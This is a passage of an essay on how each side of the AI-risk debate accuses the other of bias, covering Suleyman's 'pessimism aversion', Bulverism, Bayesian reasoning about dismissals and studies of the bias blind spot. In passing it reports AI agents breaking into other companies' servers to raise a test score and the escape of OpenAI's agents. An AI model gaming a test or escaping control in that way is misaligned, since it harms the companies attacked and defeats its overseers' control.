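Outside assessment would help both when news is blocked and when people honestly disagree, since both groups in the forecasting study said that findings from a body like METR would affect their estimates. The best evidence that it can work comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

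For AI, this suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the evaluator. OpenAI itself brought in METR after the Hugging Face incident, and the researchers OpenAI dismissed urged it to keep its promise to let outside monitors work within the company. Independent checks can also expose exaggerated claims. When Google announced in May 2026 that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody outside the company could check the result.

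People who dismiss a warning because they dislike the proposed remedy should be offered a different one. In Campbell and Kay's experiment, Republicans accepted a climate forecast more often when it came with a policy they liked, so a minister who rejects limits on AI companies might listen to the same warning if it came with a proposal for better vaccines or stronger computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan favour measures of this kind. But the experiment measured only belief, and a popular policy that does too little could satisfy people while leaving them in danger.

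When rivalry keeps companies from acting, the remedy is binding rules, because better information does not change the payoffs. In the two-company game, a fine of more than 5 for racing would make pausing the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. The most encouraging precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and to restrict trade in them with countries that did not join. The world has since stopped using almost all of them. However, the manufacturers could switch to substitutes, and an AI company that pauses has nothing comparable to sell.

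Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that controls like those on nuclear weapons would work for AI. Nuclear controls have required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military force, and they worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The core techniques for building it are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect a hostile state could match the leading systems within months.

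A weaker rule might still be enough if companies could check on one another. With a fine of 2, each company in the game would race if it expected the other to race, but pause if it was sure the other had paused. Inspectors whom both companies trusted could provide that assurance and so get both to pause, which the fine alone could not do.

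## Calling the other side biased

Suleyman uses pessimism aversion to explain why warnings fail, but he also applies the term to people who disagree with him, including some who are gloomier about technology than he is. In *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review of *The Coming Wave* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs draw attention to a passage near the end of the book. Suleyman and Bhaskar's fourth step towards containment is that critics should help to build technology. Too many critics, they write, "fall into the pessimism-aversion trap" of the elites. As Mitcham and Fuchs read the passage, such critics will not recognise how little power they have, and they put too much faith in theoretical frameworks and opinion articles calling for regulation.

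Suleyman and Bhaskar make a similar charge in the previous chapter, where they call regulation "the classic pessimism-averse answer" because proposing it lets people sound concerned while leaving the problem to someone else. They add that elites will debate the dangers in private but are afraid to be honest about them in public. Pessimism aversion now covers executives who reject a warning, people who accept it and do nothing, people who accept it and propose rules, and critics who publish their objections. It clearly excludes only people who, like Suleyman, accept the warning publicly and build the technology.

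Suleyman himself offered regulation as the answer in the month the book came out. *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'* (Confino, 2023) quotes him as saying that it was "just nonsense" to panic about whether governments could regulate AI, since they would apply frameworks that had worked before, as with aviation and the internet. He also suggested specific limits, such as a licence for work on AI that improves itself, and the chapter objects to treating regulation as an easy answer, not to regulation itself. But if a critic had written the same words in a newspaper, that critic would have looked much like the people he and Bhaskar describe.

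Asking critics to build has some merit, because people who have made a system know where its safeguards are likely to fail. Noema's *Containing AI In Open Societies* lists it among Suleyman's remedies, along with involving governments from the start. However, a critic who joins a technology company comes to depend on it for salary and reputation, and Suleyman himself thinks security makes people averse to bad news. Some critics had already done what he asks. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, complained in his review that Suleyman highlights his own warnings but never mentions or cites any of the women Rolling Stone had recently profiled for theirs. One of them, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, had co-led a team on AI ethics inside Google until 2020.

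Mitcham and Fuchs ask whether Suleyman himself shows the pessimism aversion he diagnoses in others. They find several of his ten steps naive, especially an "Apollo program" for AI safety. The economist Richard Nelson once contrasted putting a man on the moon with lifting people out of poverty, and they think making AI safe is more like the second. This is a serious objection to the programme whether or not Suleyman is averse to pessimism. Suleyman and Bhaskar do admit that their steps might fail.

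Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain, uses the term differently in his review for Air University. He accepts that leaders commonly reject narratives they see as negative, but he finds the book too alarmist. He thinks Suleyman and Bhaskar dwell on the worst cases and neglect the chance that societies will adapt gradually. He also thinks their repetition can sound desperate, which does little to win over reluctant leaders. Khooshabeh and Underwood, writing in another American military journal, wanted a more hopeful vision of how to meet the danger.

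Worley's review shows that someone can believe in the bias and reject the forecast. Yet his review fits Suleyman's glossary definition of pessimism aversion, because Worley plays down a narrative he finds too negative.

### Explaining a mistake before finding one

C. S. Lewis named this way of arguing in his essay "Bulverism" (1941). He invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother tells his father that he says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone again, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain what caused the error.

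Lewis thought we should ask whether a belief is true before asking why someone holds it. Suppose a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. Others can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by checking his arithmetic. His psychology is relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case it may help explain the mistake. A forecast about AI is much harder to check than a bank balance, so people are more tempted to skip checking it.

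Bulver's method is one form of the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim by its origin. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, comes close to this fallacy from the sceptical side. He connects fears of superintelligence with science fiction, religious longing, charlatanism and the interests of the AI industry, and suggests that scientists' fondness for science fiction may indicate insensitivity to real life. But ideas from novels sometimes prove correct. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that made such bombs possible.

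Grba also objects that in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world but does not explain how one would arise. Readers can weigh that objection without knowing Bostrom's tastes or motives.

A diagnosis can also become impossible to refute. The philosopher Karl Popper complained that Marxists blamed class interest for resistance to their theory, and Freudians blamed repression. Someone could use pessimism aversion in the same way, by saying that a sceptic who gives no reasons is in denial, one who gives reasons is rationalising, and one who gets angry has heard an uncomfortable truth. These reactions are not evidence for the diagnosis if no reaction could count against it.

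Suleyman does not go that far. He and Bhaskar spend most of the book arguing for the risks directly, and Mitcham and Fuchs, who dislike many of the proposals, call these arguments compelling. One concerns WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. Its makers used a tool that had leaked from the American security services. The attack caused as much as $8 billion in damage, and it might have been worse if a 22-year-old hacker had not found a web address in the code and bought it for $10.69, which let him stop the attack. Whatever a reader feels about the case, it is evidence that states cannot always keep dangerous software to themselves.

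In chapter 6, Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that scepticism and pessimism aversion "are not unreasonable responses, given there is much uncertainty". This is hard to reconcile with their first chapter, which defines pessimism aversion as misguided analysis. In chapter 12, they say that people who dismiss catastrophe are discounting objective facts, and they give facts against which a reader can check this claim.

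Suleyman is also at fault, though less than Bulver. He introduces his diagnosis of pessimism aversion before the evidence, and later stretches it to cover people who accept the evidence but disagree with him about what to do.

### What a biased opinion is worth

If technology executives really are biased against bad news, a listener should give less weight to their reassurance, and a simple calculation shows how much less.

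Suppose the listener initially gives a new risk a 10% chance of being real, and the executives then dismiss it. How much this should reassure the listener depends on how often the executives dismiss real risks and how often they dismiss unreal ones. Say they dismiss 30% of real risks and 90% of unreal ones. Out of 1,000 such risks, 100 are real, and the executives dismiss 30 of those. They also dismiss 810 of the 900 unreal ones. Only 30 of the 840 risks they dismiss are real, so the chance falls from 10% to about 4%.

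Now suppose the executives dislike bad news so much that they dismiss 80% of real risks. They still dismiss 810 unreal ones, but now they also dismiss 80 real ones, so about 9% of the 890 risks they dismiss are real. Their reassurance is almost worthless, but it doesn't raise the chance that the risk is real above the listener's initial 10%. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a gloomy forecast is probably true because the executives are biased against such forecasts.

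In general, if *p* is the chance before anyone speaks, *r* the share of real risks that the speaker dismisses and *u* the share of unreal ones:

chance after a dismissal = (*p* × *r*) ÷ (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *u*)

A dismissal is evidence that the danger is real only if *r* is larger than *u*, meaning the speaker is more likely to dismiss a real risk than an imaginary one. This can happen when people are hiding something. If a company issues reassuring statements only after its own tests go badly, each statement gives outsiders a reason to worry. It might also happen under Suleyman's stricter definition, because people driven by fear could be most likely to dismiss the threats they find most convincing. But someone would have to show that this happens often enough to outweigh the ordinary tendency to dismiss weak claims more readily than strong ones.

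The same method works for warnings. Each speaker in this table either dismisses a risk or warns about it, and the listener always starts at 10%.

| Speaker | Dismisses real risks | Dismisses unreal risks | Chance after a dismissal | Chance after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge | 30% | 90% | 4% | 44% |
| Poor judge who dislikes bad news | 80% | 90% | 9% | 18% |
| Very reluctant to warn | 80% | 99% | 8% | 69% |
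| Quick to warn | 5% | 20% | 3% | 12% |

The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured these rates for technology executives, but they show why a warning from someone very reluctant to give one can be stronger evidence than a warning from a good judge. The reluctant speaker almost never raises a false alarm. Yoshua Bengio's change of mind impressed people partly for this reason, since he had spent decades building the technology he came to fear. Hardly anyone should change their mind because of one more warning from someone who warns about nearly everything.

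Agreement among biased people is weaker evidence than it seems. If a dozen poor judges who dislike bad news each dismissed the risk independently, the chance would fall to about 3%, slightly lower than after a single dismissal by the good judge. But the executives in Suleyman's boardroom could hear one another. If eleven of them followed the twelfth, the listener has heard only one independent opinion and should keep the estimate at about 9%.

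In these calculations, the speaker's opinion is the only evidence. Once an executive gives a reason, the listener can examine it, and the executive's character matters much less.

### The same charge in reverse

People who are relaxed about AI also question the judgment and motives of people who fear it. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, called the alarm a moral panic in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). Borrowing terms from the history of Prohibition, he divided those raising the alarm into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from regulation. He acknowledged that a moral panic can grow out of a legitimate concern.

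Like Suleyman, Andreessen also argued the case directly. He said that AI has no goals, because evolution did not shape it as it shaped animals, and that it will not come to life any more than a toaster will. He is right about evolution, but AI can pursue a goal without having evolved or being alive. The AI agents that broke into other companies' servers in July 2026 were trying to raise a test score.

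Four months after the essay, Andreessen published a manifesto. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev compare it with one text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. They report that Andreessen dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and treats optimism as a moral duty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute complains that AI laboratories and researchers are not approaching the problem seriously, which is a milder accusation and concerns their conduct rather than their character. Because the comparison uses only one text for each camp, it can't show which camp makes such accusations more often.

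The closest argument to Suleyman's from the opposing side appeared in the British magazine Spiked, days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. In *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, Norman Lewis asks why so many clever people can imagine only the worst, and answers that elites have a diminished view of human agency. Suleyman, by contrast, thinks elites reject dark forecasts because they cannot face them. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who signed the statement, belong to the elite in both accounts, but neither writer proposes a way to find out which account is true of them.

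Norman Lewis does make one claim that others can check. He wrote that the technology behind ChatGPT could only repeat language without understanding a word of it. The progress of AI since 2023 has made that much harder to defend, though no amount of progress could disprove his account of the elites.

Gloom may have emotional rewards too. Adam Thierer, a policy researcher who favours light regulation, quotes the journalist Clive Thompson's remark that "doomsaying is emotionally self-protective". Others point to negativity bias, the tendency to weigh bad things more heavily than good ones. Claire Robertson and colleagues reported in 2023 that each extra negative word in a headline of average length on the website Upworthy raised the click rate by 2.3%. This could explain why alarming articles about AI spread. But psychologists have also found that people underweight bad news about their own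 risks, so both sides can cite a real bias in their favour. *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* relays several other explanations for the hurry to regulate, including decades of dystopian entertainment and large companies that may welcome rules.

The suspicion that alarm about AI is marketing grew in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei said he mostly agreed, and soon afterwards he called for a slowdown, which Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported. In *The men building AI want us to fear it* (2026), Samrat X and Manoj Sharma describe a public divided between people who believe the danger, people who think the executives are trying to fool everyone, and people who don't know. They propose a fourth camp, which holds that the executives may be trying to fool us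 and that AI may also kill us.

The arithmetic supports them, because if a company would warn of danger whether or not there was any, its warning shouldn't change a listener's 10% estimate of the danger. Showing that the warning is marketing removes one reason for alarm but isn't evidence of safety. Marketing also can't explain every warning. Coxon had just given up his job when he gave his warning, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 before he gave his. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction seemed a reasonable estimate to him, but that nobody really knows how to estimate it.

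El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes further and says that the idea of existential risk mainly serves to distract people from surveillance and from the concentration of power in a few companies. He adds that a financial bubble has inflated the idea. He also wrote, in November 2025, that no AI system had shown sustained self-improvement and that nobody had observed dangerous misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Within a year, Anthropic's report on AI speeding up AI development and the escape of OpenAI's agents had weakened those two claims. Neither event affected his claim about the purpose the idea serves, because that claim never depended on whether the danger was real.

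### Testing whether alarm distracts

The charge of distraction is easier to test than most, since it implies that people who hear about extinction will worry less about other harms. When Suleyman made the charge in 2023, he had in mind neglected issues such as privacy, bias, facial recognition and online moderation. That June, *Nature* had published an editorial against "fearmongering narratives about existential risks", which *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes. *Attention on existential risk from AI* records the other side's reply that the two concerns can coexist.

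*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper's style so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

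The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. This second effect was weaker in the third study and not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

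One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The third study, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. Every group in that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

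This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants answered straight after reading a few headlines, and they could worry about a second danger without giving anything up. A newspaper has limited pages, and a ministry has a limited budget and staff. El Louadi complains partly that talk of extinction diverts money and policymakers' attention, and Hoes and Gilardi did not measure either. Researchers could do so by comparing what governments spent on present harms before and after they set up bodies to study extreme risks.

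One response to the study shows how to accuse somebody of bias without concluding too much from it. When Hoes announced the results, she referred to existential risk as "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls this obnoxious and takes it as a sign that she leans against such fears, but still accepts her result: "The finding remains the finding." If she does lean that way, there is some reason to trust her more, because her result undermines a charge that people with her supposed sympathies like to make. A rare warning from a reluctant speaker carries extra weight for the same reason.

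### Bias looks clearer in other people

Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross coined the term "bias blind spot" for people's habit of seeing bias in others more readily than in themselves. In surveys they published in 2002, people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In another study, participants who had rated themselves above average still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading how a common bias could have produced such ratings.

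In experiments published in 2008, Kathleen Kennedy and Pronin found that people saw those who disagreed with them as biased, and that those who saw an opponent as biased chose more combative ways of dealing with that opponent. The opponents then judged the combative people to be biased and less worth cooperating with, so each side gave the other new reasons to make the accusation. A sceptic accused of "denial" and a campaigner accused of "moral panic" may both become harder to persuade.

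Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, used a less direct method, because people who are asked whether they are biased may want to look good. They gave 1,014 people 16 everyday situations in which an earlier opinion could colour a judgement. In one, a professor assesses a job candidate whose record is average but whom the professor likes. Half of the participants predicted their own reaction, and the others predicted the reaction of somebody such as "Nancy". On a scale from −4 to +4, where a positive score meant that earlier opinions would win, the predictions averaged 0.26 for other people and 0.02 for the participants themselves, who in effect expected their own opinions to make no difference.

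The gap was widest among people who believed most strongly that bias is common. A book that teaches readers about a new bias may therefore make them quicker to see it in others but no quicker to see it in themselves. In a later experiment, the gap disappeared when participants predicted their own reaction and another person's side by side. They may have become harder on themselves, or only kinder to the other person.

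Expertise does not seem to stop people from seeing more bias in others than in themselves. *Biases in ecological research* reports a survey in which scientists rated the risk of bias as much lower in their own studies than in those of others in their field. The difference was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. This links seniority with complacency, but only about one's own objectivity, so it does not clearly support Suleyman. A senior researcher can be equally sure of being objective while predicting doom.

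### When the charge is fair

Some charges of bias are justified. By the mid-1950s the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies disputed this for decades, and a 1969 memo from one of them, Brown & Williamson, contains the words "Doubt is our product". Critics of the companies could follow C. S. Lewis's order, which is to show that someone is wrong before explaining why. They had shown from studies of smokers that the companies were wrong, and they had separate evidence of the companies' motives from the companies' own files.

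Nobody can yet show which side is right about the largest AI risks, because their likelihood is still in dispute. Anyone who accuses the other side of bias therefore needs evidence that does not depend on who is right. If Suleyman's only evidence that the executives were biased was that they dismissed his forecast, he would be assuming the forecast was right to prove the bias. Andreessen would be making the same mistake if his only evidence of panic was that people were alarmed. Internal documents would be better evidence in both cases. An email in which a chief executive admitted to burying a bad test result would count against the reassurers, and one that admitted to exaggerating a danger to win rules against smaller rivals would count equally against the alarmed.

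Without documents, an accuser can check whether someone treats equally good evidence differently depending on which way it points. An executive might quote a laboratory's tests when they show that AI can diagnose disease, but call the same laboratory's tests unrealistic when they show that AI can break into a bank. A campaigner might publicise an alarming experiment on 20 conversations, but reject a reassuring one because 20 conversations are too few. Both would deserve to be called biased. Their bias would give others a reason to check their claims more carefully, but it wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

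People who accuse others of bias should declare their own stake in the argument. Andreessen's investments are a reason to be cautious about his account of panic, and a safety researcher whose grant depends on public concern has a similar but smaller interest. Suleyman sells AI, and in 2026 he also warned against how a competitor was making it.

Studying an audience's psychology is less objectionable when the aim is to communicate rather than to win the argument. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, ask why warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth and cannot connect the warnings to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. This may well be good advice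 for a campaign, but some of the people unmoved by the warnings may have considered them and concluded that extinction was unlikely. A campaigner who treats every such reaction as a psychological barrier will not learn what those people's objections were.

Wang and Jeon's side-by-side comparison suggests that anyone about to call an opponent biased could first picture an ally behaving the same way. Someone who thinks a minister is avoiding the problem by saying "regulation" would then have to decide what to think of Suleyman's September 2023 interview.
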